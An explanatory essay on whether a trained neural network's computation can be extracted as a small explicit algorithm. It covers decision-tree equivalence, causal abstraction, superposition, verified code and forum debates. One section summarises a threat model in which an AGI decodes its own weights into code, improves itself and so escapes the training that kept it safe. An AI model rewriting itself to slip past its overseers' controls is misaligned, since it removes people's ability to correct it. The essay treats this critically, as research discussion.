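# Can the computation learned by a neural network be rewritten as a small explicit algorithm?

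## What a trained network computes, and what extracting an algorithm would mean

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers using a large set of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Engineers write a short procedure that starts from random weights and adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are good enough to use. Image classifiers and the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are made this way. A programmer cannot read the finished network like ordinary code, because the file holds little besides numbers, often billions of them.

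An explicit algorithm, such as long division, is a procedure in named steps, rules and variables that a person can read and a computer can run. Researchers disagree about whether a trained network's computation could be rewritten as a small algorithm of this kind. Some expect to find compact procedures in the weights, which would run faster as ordinary code. Others hold that open-ended patterns, such as those of language, need a great many weighted numbers acting at once, so no short program could replace those numbers. Much of this dispute depends on what "small" and "rewritten" mean.

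### Layers, training and attention

A network works in layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, x, and holds a rectangular table of weights, the matrix W. To get one output number, the computer multiplies every input by the matching weight in one row of the table and adds up the products. Doing this for all the rows is a matrix multiplication. The layer then adds a constant to each result (the bias, b) and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

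output = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

Each output number is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because multiplying by several matrices in turn is the same as multiplying once by their product.

Training changes only the weights and biases. *microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, implements the whole process for a miniature language model in 200 lines of Python. The program takes first names one at a time from a file of about 32,000, and the model learns to predict the next character from 27 possibilities, the letters of the alphabet plus a marker for the edge of a name. The loss measures how badly it predicts. With random weights the loss is about 3.3, the same as for random guessing among 27 characters. At each step, the program calculates for every weight whether a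 slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much, and then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After 1,000 steps of one name each, which take about a minute in total on a laptop, the loss is around 2.37. This means the model now typically gives the right character about one chance in eleven, up from one in 27.

Microgpt is a transformer, the design behind today's large language models. A transformer adds attention to plain layers. Attention is the only step that passes information from one position in the text to another. At each position, the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query's entries by the matching entries of each key so far and adds the results to get a score for each position. It then converts the scores into proportions that sum to one and averages the values, weighted by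 those proportions. The proportions depend on the text, although the matrices stay fixed after training. Ordinary layers then process each position separately, and large models repeat attention and these layers a hundred times or more.

### The short program and the long table

Karpathy describes the 200 lines as the full algorithmic content of what a model of this type needs, and the rest as efficiency. That is a fair description of the learning algorithm, the human-written procedure that adjusts the weights. But a trained language model also includes the weights, which hold what it learned from the data. The same code runs before training, when the output is close to random letters, and after it, when the output includes "anna", "kamon" and "karai". It would produce city names if the model were trained on a file of them.

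Microgpt has 4,192 weights. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.6 billion by Karpathy's count, and modern large models have hundreds of billions. The learned computation is what a trained network does with an input, as determined by its weights. Everyone agrees that the learning algorithm is short, but whether the learned computation can also be written as a short algorithm is an open question.

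### Rewriting a network as rules

Very small networks are easy to rewrite as explicit algorithms. For example, a network with one input, x, two ReLU units and one output can compute the absolute value of x. One unit multiplies x by 1, the other multiplies it by −1, both biases are zero, and the output is the sum of the two activations. If x is −3, the multiplications give −3 and 3, ReLU turns these into 0 and 3, and the output is 3. If x is 5, the activations are 5 and 0, and the output is 5.

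We can extract rules from the network by checking which units are on, meaning that the input to their ReLU is positive. Two units allow four combinations. If only the x unit is on, x is positive and the output is x. If only the −x unit is on, x is negative and the output is −x. If both are off, x is zero and so is the output. Both can't be on, because x can't be both positive and negative. The network can therefore be rewritten without matrices as one rule that gives the same output for every number: if x is negative, return −x; otherwise, return x.

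The trick works on any network made of ReLU layers. Within a single on/off pattern, each ReLU either passes its number through or outputs 0, which is the same as multiplying by 1 or 0, so all the layers together reduce to one matrix. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, can identify the pattern and select the matching formula. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one in which information only runs forward) has a tree with exactly the same output on every input.

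The trouble is that the tree can be very large. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives the construction in detail. Each unit becomes one level of the tree, where the branch taken depends on whether a weighted sum of the inputs is above zero. In the paper's worked example, which has hidden layers of two and three units, the number of branches doubles with each unit and reaches 32 after the fifth. In general, a network with n ReLU units can produce up to 2ⁿ branches. A network with 300 units is tiny by present standards, but its tree could have about 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

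This figure is an upper bound, and real networks can have far fewer patterns. The absolute-value network, for example, had one pattern that no input could produce. For one layer of 100 units with two inputs, the standard formula gives at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 patterns, compared with the roughly 10³⁰ given by 2ⁿ. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) proves that for deep networks with random weights, the average count grows at most roughly as the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. Hanin and Rolnick also trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and found that the count along a flat two-dimensional slice of the input space changed little during training. These lower counts depend on having few inputs. When the inputs outnumber the units, the bound is again 2ⁿ, and the vectors passed through a large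 language model are 10,000 numbers long or more.

The exact method works on small controllers. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) converted networks for two standard toy problems, getting a weak car up a hill and balancing a pole on a cart. They discarded branches that no input could reach, and showed that the size of the tree then grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. Monke and colleagues prune more, building only the branches that the training data reach. They extrapolate that a network of 10,000 hidden units would then take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 6 × 10⁴⁹ years for an earlier exact method. However, an input with an unfamiliar pattern has no branch until someone adds one. The construction is only approximate for networks that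 use smooth activation functions instead of ReLU. It also can't represent attention exactly, because attention multiplies together quantities computed from the input.

*Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) points out that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves, because the branches share weights. The equivalence can therefore also be read as showing that the network is a compressed version of the list of rules. A large network may still have a short program, but listing on/off patterns is unlikely to find it. Any search for one must use some regularity in the computation that the patterns do not show.

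### Short, fast, readable

"Small" can mean that a program is short (counting any tables of numbers it needs), that it runs quickly, or that a person can read it and follow why it works. People who speak of a small algorithm inside a network often seem to want all three, but a program with one of these properties may lack the others.

Microgpt is short and readable but slow because it handles one number at a time. A reader commenting on Karpathy's code reported that a version that does the same mathematics with NumPy, a library for working on whole arrays of numbers, ran about 250 times faster.

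By contrast, the complete decision tree for a 300-unit network would be quick to run but too large for any storage device to hold. It would need only about 300 tests to give an answer, because each input goes through one test per unit. Even a tree of manageable size may be hard to read, since every test is still a weighted sum over many inputs. Monke and colleagues concede that their exact trees may be too complex to understand, and they add a separate calculation that ranks the inputs by importance.

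In Chang and colleagues' work on controllers, proving properties of the controller took up to 21 times less time with the tree than with the network on the car problem, and up to half the time on the pole problem. They still suggest using the tree for the proofs and the network for the steering. A rewritten version can therefore be useful for checking even if nobody wants to run it. Showing that a network has a readable equivalent doesn't mean the equivalent will run faster, and a fast replacement may not help explain the network.

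### Degrees of extraction

Extraction means producing an explicit algorithm from a trained network. Extraction that translates the network's weights into a program is also called decompilation, and the tree construction is an example. A program's faithfulness is how closely it matches the network, which can be judged at three levels of strictness.

The lowest standard is the same outputs on tested inputs. This is easy to check, but a table of recorded answers would pass. The next is the same outputs on all inputs, which usually takes a proof, like the theorem about trees, unless there are few enough inputs to test them all. The most demanding standard is the same internal steps. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) requires a faithful interpretation to match the model's behaviour and also reflect its internal decision process.

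Networks can produce the same outputs through different internal steps. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) devised six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four procedures sort the list and two count. Sun and Toneva built 100 transformers for each procedure, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. They then used the models' internal activations to score how hard the procedures were to tell apart, with 1 meaning impossible. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures.

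Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm's internal steps by running the network on two inputs, copying an internal value from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. For example, if we run the absolute-value network on 5 but overwrite the −x unit with its value from the run on −3, the units hold 5 and 3, and the output is 8. A program that adds the positive part of x and the negative part of x also gives 8 under the same swap. The one-line rule has a different inner variable, which records whether x is negative. If we swap in that variable's value from the −3 run, the rule returns −5. The network can never return −5 after a swap of its units' values, because neither unit ever holds a negative number. The rule therefore gives the right output for every x but misdescribes how the network computes it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language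 Models* (2024) explains that an algorithm that passes every such swap is an exact abstraction of the network. For large models, researchers generally settle for an approximate one.

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for these internal steps. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) describe its aim as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a network's low-level details, and they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The term's meaning is not entirely settled, and *Mechanistic?* (2024) records both a narrow sense, finding causal mechanisms that explain all or part of the path from input to output, and a narrower one that requires the complete path. Even a careful search may not find a single answer, because earlier work cited by Sun and Toneva found that several algorithms can fit the same part of a network and that one algorithm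 can fit several parts.

### Concepts spread over many units

A variable in a program has a name and a place in memory, but information in a network may have neither. In a distributed representation, a concept is a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many concepts. The alternative is one unit per concept, like neuroscience's hypothetical "grandmother cell", which would respond only to one's grandmother. Four on/off units can stand for four concepts if each concept has its own unit, but the units have sixteen possible states in combination. When a network uses distributed representations, inspecting units one at a time does not reveal what it represents, so anyone trying to understand it must first find the right combinations.

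Superposition is a more specific hypothesis, that networks store more concepts than they have units by letting the codes overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) popularised the idea and likens it to a network simulating a larger one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with three colours stored in two numbers. Red is the point (1, 0), and green and blue are points at equal angles around a circle, (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). A mixture is the sum of its ingredients. If a mixture can contain all three colours, different mixtures can land on the same point. A dark red, one third red and nothing else, lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If no mixture may contain more than two of the three, each point represents only one mixture. The scheme therefore relies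 on sparsity, meaning that only a few of the possible concepts are present at once. In such a network, an extracted variable would correspond to a direction across many units, overlapping with the directions of other variables. Whether the neurons of large models mix concepts in this way is disputed.

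## The case that learned computation can be written out as explicit, faster code

Some people who expect extraction to succeed also expect the extracted code to run faster than the network and make it unnecessary. RicG, a user of the web forum LessWrong, states this idea boldly in the post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. RicG means the idea as a warning, because an AI might write the faster code for itself.

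### An AI that rewrites itself

RicG's post describes how an AGI could improve itself without another training run. The AGI would study its own weights until it could write down the algorithms it uses to think, then replace some or all of its matrices with code. Because code is easier to reason about than weights, the AGI could see what to change, and each improved version would be better at finding the next change. It would need its weights and "pen and paper", but not the supercomputer that trained it. RicG was answering people who doubted that an AI could improve itself very quickly, given how long and expensive it is to train a better neural network. RicG expects the rewritten AGI to escape whatever training had kept the original network well behaved, and so wants laboratories to stop AI systems from examining their own weights.

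The post lists several assumptions about safety, such as that powerful systems will be common before anyone knows how to control them. Its self-improvement argument depends on five assumptions. Networks must be convertible into algorithms, and those algorithms must be easier to reason about than the weights. Software must be able to go well beyond what trained networks can achieve. Each improvement must lead to enough further improvement that the process speeds up instead of dying out. The code must also run efficiently on the available hardware.

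RicG is least sure about the hardware ("maybe my shakiest hypothesis"), because graphics processors, or GPUs, already multiply matrices extremely well. This is a serious doubt. A GPU built for AI can do around 10¹⁵ multiplications and additions a second on large matrices, while one core of an ordinary processor takes perhaps 10¹⁰ steps a second through branching code. Code running on one core would therefore have to do the job in roughly 100,000 times fewer steps to keep up. That is easy for adding two numbers, since a language model uses billions of multiplications to do what a processor does in one instruction, but nobody knows whether it is possible for writing an essay.

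The post allows for a partial conversion. The AI could rewrite the parts of the network that do its general reasoning and leave other parts, such as whatever handles aesthetic taste, as they are.

In the comments Seth Herd, another LessWrong user, objected that there is no known way to turn what networks do into an algorithm. RicG replied with the example of a small transformer that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). Researchers worked out its roundabout method, and a few lines of ordinary code do the same job much faster. RicG expects that networks are typically crude approximations of algorithms that a designer could write better, because training has to reach an algorithm through small steps that each bring an improvement. Similarly, evolution never produced steel bones, which would be stronger, because no series of useful intermediate steps leads to them. In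 another comment RicG guessed that converting even GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, into explicit code might make it dramatically faster and cheaper.

The modular addition example supports a weaker conclusion than the one RicG draws. The fast code comes from mathematics that people knew long before anyone trained the network, so an engineer who recognises the task can discard the network's method. This works whenever someone already has a good algorithm for the task. In the interesting cases nobody does, and the engineer has only the method in the weights to work from.

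Herd accepted the point for arithmetic but doubted it for most other thinking, partly because brains seem to do most of their work efficiently already. Herd also objected that a converted network would run faster but lose the ability to learn. RicG replied that the proposal concerns only the learned algorithm, not the learning algorithm, and that better learning algorithms may exist too. This answers part of the objection. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so a converted version would lose little in daily use, but its makers would have to repeat the conversion after every round of retraining.

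### Weights as machine code

A commenter in another LessWrong discussion reached a similar conclusion from the goals of interpretability research. The commenter compares a network's weights to machine code, the long list of elementary instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Machine code is almost unreadable, but engineers can often work back from it to something like the source. In the commenter's view, training produces programs made of artificial neurons, and interpretability is hard because researchers have to start from the equivalent of machine code. They hope to recover the algorithm that training found, so an enormous decision tree with the same outputs would not count.

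The commenter goes on to argue that if they can recover it, then a readable high-level program exists. It would look much like "good old-fashioned AI", systems built from explicit symbols and rules. Anyone who believes interpretability can succeed should therefore also believe that people could, in principle, have written such a system directly.

This leaves the question of why brains and the best AI systems both consist of huge numbers of simple connected units. The commenter argues that such units suit processes that can select for a result without a design for producing it, as evolution and training do. Computers also already consist of huge numbers of simple, uniform units, their transistors. If intelligence needs such a substrate, the transistors supply it, so the software can take any form and doesn't need to add a second layer of simple units.

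The transistor argument is sound, but it shows only that some program computes what the network computes. That was already clear, because every neural network runs on transistors as a program made up of a little code and a long table of weights. The argument doesn't establish whether a program without the long table could do the same computation, which is the question in dispute.

The comparison with machine code has a different weakness, which is that a trained network has no source program to recover. Compiled code keeps traces of its source, such as functions, loops and variables that stay at one address, whereas training starts from random numbers. The weights may still end up with the structure of good code, as they have in some small networks, but researchers have to establish this for each network.

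Interpretability as a whole doesn't depend on it either. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, a review of the field, lists better control of AI behaviour and better monitoring among the benefits of understanding a network's mechanisms. Detecting one dangerous mechanism helps with monitoring, even if the rest of the network is not understood. The commenter's inference holds only for the most complete kind of interpretability.

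### Learning with networks and running verified code

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want explicit code for a different reason: people can prove things about it. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they propose using neural networks to discover algorithms and knowledge, then running something other than the networks. They expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks.

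Tegmark and Omohundro argue that networks work so well because training can improve them through small changes to their weights. Programs are hard to improve this way because changing one character usually breaks them, and the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, so nobody can find a good one by trying them all. But this advantage no longer matters once training has ended. The finished network is then just one of many ways of computing in parallel, and they see no reason why a verified replacement should perform worse. They think it may even be more efficient, and point out that older methods beat networks at interpolation in low dimensions, which means estimating values between known points when there are only a few inputs. That is weak support for a claim about language models, whose vectors are far longer. Their plan could still work if the code only kept pace with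 the network, because they could still verify it, but RicG's scenario requires code that is faster than the network.

Under the plan, AI finds the algorithms and knowledge. People, with AI's help, write a specification, an exact statement of what the code must do. AI then writes the code and a formal proof that the code meets the specification. A small program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI or even read what it wrote. For MetaMath, a system for formal mathematics, 300 lines of Python are enough for this checker.

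Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so Tegmark and Omohundro rely on splitting long proofs into shorter ones. If a long proof has 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, then two proofs of half the length have 2²⁰ each, or about two million together. Human-written programs split well because programmers organise them into functions, but it is far from clear that code extracted from a network would. Tegmark and Omohundro call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy formal verification, so extraction would have to tidy them up first.

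Tegmark and Omohundro suggest two ways to do this. The first is for an AI to write out its own knowledge, as a physicist writes down the law by which objects fall. Humans are the only species that does this at all well, and Tegmark and Omohundro concede that it may require an AGI, in which case the method would arrive too late to make the first AGI safe. The second is for another AI to study the first one's weights. The speaker in the talk *Provably Safe AI* calls this second system an "AI neuroscientist" and gives a toy example, made with Ziming Liu, in which a network learns to add and an automatic procedure distils what it learned into verifiable code that loops over the digits. MIPS, a system described on the website of IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics, also turns trained networks into Python without human help.

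By late 2025, the proof-writing half of the plan had advanced quickly. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported on "vericoding", in which a person writes only the specification and an AI writes the code and the proof. Language models succeeded on 82% of problems in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving that existing code is correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. According to the newsletter *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025), the benchmark included 6,174 new problems, and adding a plain-language description made little difference.

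These tests don't involve extracting an algorithm from a network. A model can write a sorting function and prove it correct without anyone knowing how the model's own weights work. The tests also start from a finished specification, which doesn't exist for much of what networks do well. Nobody has a formal definition of a good translation, for example. Tegmark and Omohundro can reply that a specification need only cover the properties that matter, and their own example is a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Such a specification may be enough for safety, but it isn't enough for replacing a network, because a computer that lets nobody in also meets it.

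Extracting code from large networks remains a goal. Tegmark (2026), in the September talk *Neural network interpretability*, said the "ultimate interpretability challenge" is to get AI systems to "self-export" what they have learned into verified code. Work on proofs about real transformers is more modest. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) takes the part of a transformer that handles one task and turns claims about it into statements that an automatic solver can check. The proofs cover a finite set of inputs and a restricted set of possible outputs.

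### From a mechanism to a short program

All three arguments treat the fact that a network computes something definite as reason to hope that a compact program computes it too. That inference fails if, for example, the network computes a random table, in which a coin flip assigns yes or no to each of the roughly one million strings of 20 bits. A ReLU network can reproduce this table perfectly with one hidden unit per string, which outputs 1 for that string and 0 for every other. The final layer adds up the units whose answer is yes. We know exactly how this network works, but almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the table itself. There are 2ᴺ possible tables of N bits, but fewer than 2ᴺ⁻¹⁹ programs that are at least 20 bits shorter than the table. So fewer than one table in 500,000 has a program that saves even 20 bits.

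RicG argued in the comments that a transformer is only linear algebra with some simple nonlinear functions, so we could write it as a polynomial and drop the terms that contribute least. This is possible, but a general cubic polynomial in 10,000 variables has about 167 billion terms, and we would need a separate polynomial for each output. Nearly all the terms may be negligible, but that would have to be shown, and it is close to what RicG set out to prove.

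The best reply is that coin flips are a bad model of training. A network that had only memorised its examples would fail on new ones. Good networks succeed on new ones, so they must have picked up regularities, which make shorter descriptions possible. Tegmark and Omohundro add that language models contain recurring circuits and that researchers can sometimes split the models into modules. Success on new inputs rules out the coin-flip case, but it doesn't show how much shorter the description could get. For example, a program that replaced 100 billion weights with a billion rules would be much shorter but still large.

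Another LessWrong commenter imagined a ChatGPT that skilled programmers had written by hand in Python, with a chess engine, an algebra package, a syllable counter and a giant list of facts. The program would be very long, but a person could read any part of it. People who believe a network's computation can be extracted might settle for a program like this instead of a short one.

A short program can also be useless in practice. AIXI is a theoretical agent that fits in a single equation and would act very intelligently. But it weighs every program that could explain what it observes, so no computer can run it exactly.

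### From a short program to finding it

Even if a short, fast program exists, finding it may be infeasible. For example, the million-entry table could instead be filled with the output of a cipher, a short program that stretches a secret 256-bit key into a long run of random-looking bits. The cipher and its key would then be a very short description of the table. But unless the cipher has a flaw, someone who has only the table would have to search through about 10⁷⁷ possible keys to find that description. The weights of a network with one unit per string wouldn't help, because they contain the same information as the table.

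The commenter who compared weights to machine code answered such worries by arguing that training does find a solution, so the computation needed can't be more than a training run uses. The commenter added that training searches blindly, so a designer who understood the problem should need fewer steps. But a training run only limits the computation needed to find weights, and translating them into a program could take any amount of further work. The argument also assumes that a designer who understands the problem exists. Another participant found some encouragement in chess, where programmers got decent results with handwritten rules for judging positions. Networks later replaced those rules.

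Tegmark's better answer is to leave the search to AI. In the 2025 talk he said that "cats can't code", while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and he conjectures that this fraction grows with intelligence. If the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would ask him for the code and verify it rather than put him on board to steer. But cats and people are only two data points. Even people who can program a rocket's guidance can't write out how they recognise a friend's face. A more intelligent system might write down far more than we can but also know far more that it can't write down, in which case the fraction could fall.

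The conjecture can at least be tested. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed a collection of networks trained on data from known algorithms, such as the sorting method Quicksort. The challenge is to recover whatever algorithm each network learned. If more capable AI systems recovered more of these algorithms, that would be evidence that intelligence helps find programs. It would be weaker evidence about language models, because every task in such a collection has a short program by design.

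## The case that general pattern handling needs large distributed computation

Sorting and addition have short programs because people defined those tasks by rules. Nobody has defined recognizing a cat in a picture or giving a sensible reply that way, and some researchers doubt that such tasks have short programs. Recent arguments for this view draw on the history of brains and machines, the mathematics of evidence, the nature of everyday thinking and the physics of the brain. An argument counts against extraction only if it shows that the finished computation must stay large. Showing that people can find the computation only by training a network isn't enough, because extraction starts from a trained network.

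### Rules as approximations

This view predates language models. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defended a version of connectionism, the approach that explains or builds intelligence with many simple connected units. Smolensky agreed that people sometimes follow explicit rules, as a beginner does with a recipe. But he argued that perception and fluent speech come from a network whose units are too fine-grained to stand for concepts, and that only a description at the level of those units can be both complete and exact. In his view, rules about concepts approximate that description well, much as Newton's mechanics approximates quantum mechanics.

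One of Smolensky's examples is a small network that answers questions about an electrical circuit, such as what happens to the current when a resistance goes up. The network contains no statement of Ohm's law. Instead, its connections encode many weak constraints on which changes go together, and it settles into the state that satisfies them best. With enough time, it answers consistent questions as if it were applying the law, and it answers inconsistent ones by violating as few constraints as it can. The network may be a good model of how people think about circuits, but anyone who only wants correct answers could use Ohm's law instead.

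In the same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This is easy to explain if thoughts are made of symbols, because rules can rearrange the parts. A network isn't guaranteed to have this ability, since an engineer could build one that handles one sentence and not the other. They argued that any network that does have it must be implementing a symbol system, so the real theory of the mind would be the system's rules, with the network merely the hardware that runs them.

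Smolensky replied that a network's representations can have parts without having fixed symbols. Subtracting the pattern for an empty cup from the pattern for a cup of coffee leaves a pattern that represents coffee as it appears in a cup, a hot brown liquid. The same subtraction for a can of coffee would leave a different pattern. Language models now handle reversed sentences although nobody built symbol rules into them, which answers the worry that networks can't. But training may have produced something close to a symbol system inside the weights, which is what people who hope to extract programs are counting on.

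A more recent version of Smolensky's position comes from neuroscience. In *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020), Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argue that brains and artificial networks succeed without discovering simple rules behind their data. A network with an enormous number of parameters can fit a dense sample of the world directly and handle new cases by interpolating between old ones, whereas a scientist looks for the few parameters that generated the observations.

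A parabola shows both the strength and the limit of this method. Suppose we store the value of x² at 1,001 evenly spaced points from 0 to 1 and draw straight lines between them. The error within that range is at most 0.00000025, so the lines can replace the formula there. But if we extend the last line to x = 2, it gives about 3 instead of 4. Hasson and colleagues accept this limit, but they think organisms mostly get by because they sample their surroundings so widely that new cases fall inside the range they have already sampled.

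The parabola also shows why success by direct fit can't settle whether a short program exists. The 1,001 stored numbers work very well, but x² is a far shorter description of them. Hasson and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that a network needs to find a rule. There may be no rule as compact as x² for faces or speech, but that would need separate evidence.

### What evolution and engineers found

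The LessWrong user 1a3orn made the historical argument in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023). 1a3orn thinks nothing much easier to read than large matrices is available for building modern AI systems. The title plays on a phrase popular among people worried about AI, who complain that these systems consist of "giant inscrutable matrices" and want researchers to build them from something more readable.

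In the post, 1a3orn argues that our universe looks exactly like one in which general intelligence requires a massive number of simple, uniform, connected units. In such a universe, animals would get smarter by adding units. The most intelligent species would evolve heads so large that childbirth became dangerous, and flying species that couldn't carry the weight would pack smaller neurons more tightly. Engineers would spend years writing specialised programs for translation or image recognition, and might dismiss networks as brute force. Then, within a few years, networks that a student could put together would outperform those programs. 1a3orn says that this isn't proof, but asks anyone who disagrees what their own theory predicts.

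But a rival theory predicts the same history. If intelligence can take other forms but evolution, as RicG argued, can reach only what small useful changes lead to, we would still expect to see brains made of neurons. One commenter noted that the history is strong evidence only if the rival theory predicted that evolved intelligence would look different. If both theories give the observation a probability near 1, the ratio between them is also near 1, and seeing brains should hardly change anyone's mind. Another commenter compared brains to legs, which animals have even though wheels are more efficient on many surfaces, because an animal's moving parts have to stay connected to the rest of its body.

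Engineers' search shares much of evolution's bias, because they took the idea of artificial neurons from biology and train networks by small adjustments. Their success with neural networks is therefore not a fully independent test. Their failures with handwritten programs are better evidence, because programmers could in principle have written anything. Those failures show that people find programs for general pattern handling very hard to write, but they are weaker evidence about whether such programs exist.

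The commenter who compared weights to machine code said that networks win only at "blind development", where nobody knows how the desired algorithm works. 1a3orn answered the charge of bias by arguing that intelligence is largely the ability to enter an unfamiliar domain blind and adapt to it, as people did on the Moon and as octopuses do when they play tricks on aquarium staff. This is a good reason to think a general learner needs something as flexible as a network, but it is less clear why a skill must stay in that form once learned.

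1a3orn grants much of this, accepting for the sake of argument in the same exchange that a finished science of interpretability could turn networks into readable systems. But 1a3orn argues that people could not have found those systems without the networks. For example, a ReLU network has an equivalent decision tree, though for many tasks a method that searches directly for trees would take astronomically long to find it. The participant who had pointed to chess replied that programmers are much better than tree-searching methods, and that handwritten programs would have arrived more slowly but not astronomically so. Neither claim rules out extracting an explicit algorithm from a trained network.

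In the second half of the post, 1a3orn argues that large language models are hard to read because of what they model, not because they are made of matrices. People can write about anything that exists, might exist or couldn't exist, so any system that predicts text as well as GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model at the time) must encode an understanding of the whole world. 1a3orn predicts "with high confidence" that every such system will be hard to interpret at first, whatever its form. Matrices may even be the most readable of the options known to work. A computer processes them in orderly steps and can copy every weight exactly, whereas biological neurons fire at irregular times and measuring the strength of a single connection can take major effort.

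Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the same point with a different example in a 2025 LessWrong discussion. He imagined replacing GPT-3's 175 billion weights with 175 billion arrows in a diagram of causes and effects. A reader would learn no more from an arrow of strength 0.034 between two numbered nodes than from a weight. So changing the notation can't be enough to make a large system readable.

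Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed in the comments on 1a3orn's post that an inherently readable alternative to neural networks seemed bound to fail. But he disagreed with the suggestion that the models' form doesn't make them harder to understand. He described real networks as "weird and cursed", with superposition, muddled representations, and effects that mislead researchers about what a part is doing. Nanda admitted that he had no rigorous argument, and 1a3orn conceded that the post had made interpretability sound too easy.

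Nanda's objection helps the case for extraction a little, because a rewrite could remove any complexity that the network adds to the world's own. If the world's complexity causes all the difficulty, the rewritten system will be about as hard to read as the network. Nobody in the exchange estimated how much of the difficulty comes from the network. Another commenter thought it extremely likely that some simpler model predicts text as well as GPT-4, since 1a3orn's claim covers every possible model and one exception would refute it.

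A commenter who had studied the brain proposed a compromise that keeps the big matrices but connects them in fixed ways, through narrow channels that people can inspect. 1a3orn liked the idea but expected it to have limits, because cleverer animals seem to have more uniform, rewirable brain tissue. The commenter disagreed, saying that the long-range wiring of the human cortex is mostly in place before birth and that after a stroke the surviving neurons shift their connections only over short distances. Somebody else pointed out that artificial networks also have completely fixed wiring, and that changing the connection strengths is enough to give them great variety. Even under the compromise, each module would contain large tables of learned numbers.

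### Piles of numbers

In the 2025 discussion, a commenter who had worked around machine learning since the 1990s tried to derive the need for matrices from the problem itself. Images and sound reach a computer as large sets of numbers, and interpreting them requires weighing many pieces of evidence in complex ways. The result is a set of probabilities, because a speaker probably said one word but might have said another. The commenter concludes that such a system is "inevitably something very much like a giant matrix", or in practice several smaller ones with nonlinear steps between them. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner has a camera and a cheap computer, the best available answer about what is in view is a list such as "apple", "Coke can" and "some unknown reddish object", each with a number attached.

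A simple spam filter, which the commenter also mentions, shows how evidence turns into weights. A naive Bayes filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in ordinary mail. If "winner" appears in 10% of spam messages and 1% of ordinary ones, seeing it multiplies the odds of spam by 10. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, so a basic version of the filter computes

log-odds of spam = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

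Here xᵢ is 1 if word i is in the message and 0 if it isn't, wᵢ is the logarithm of that word's ratio, and b reflects how common spam is overall. One unit of a network computes the same weighted sum before its nonlinear step. A filter that sorted mail into twenty categories would need a row of weights for each category, and together the rows would form a matrix.

Each weight in the filter has a plain meaning because the method treats every word as separate evidence. This works tolerably well for spam but fails for images, because the brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether the image contains a cat. The evidence is in combinations of pixels, and a million-pixel image has about 500 billion pairs alone. Networks build up useful combinations layer by layer. According to the commenter, this is where the matrices grow and people lose track of what the numbers mean.

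This argument explains why networks suit perception, but it doesn't show that they are necessary. A QR code image consists of numbers like any other image, and a phone reads it using published rules for finding the corner squares and decoding the grid. Probabilities don't require a big matrix either. Newton's laws and a few figures for measurement error are enough to calculate a probability for each place where a satellite might be tomorrow. The argument therefore depends on its middle step, the claim that the evidence needs weighing in complex ways.

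Even when a computation is a giant matrix, a short program may do the same job. For example, the Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its frequencies, is a matrix with more than a million entries when applied to 1,024 samples. Because all the entries come from one formula, an algorithm called the fast Fourier transform can get the same result in roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million. A matrix of random numbers has no such shortcut. Trained weights are neither random nor the output of a known formula, and the argument from piles of numbers gives no reason to think they resemble one more than the other.

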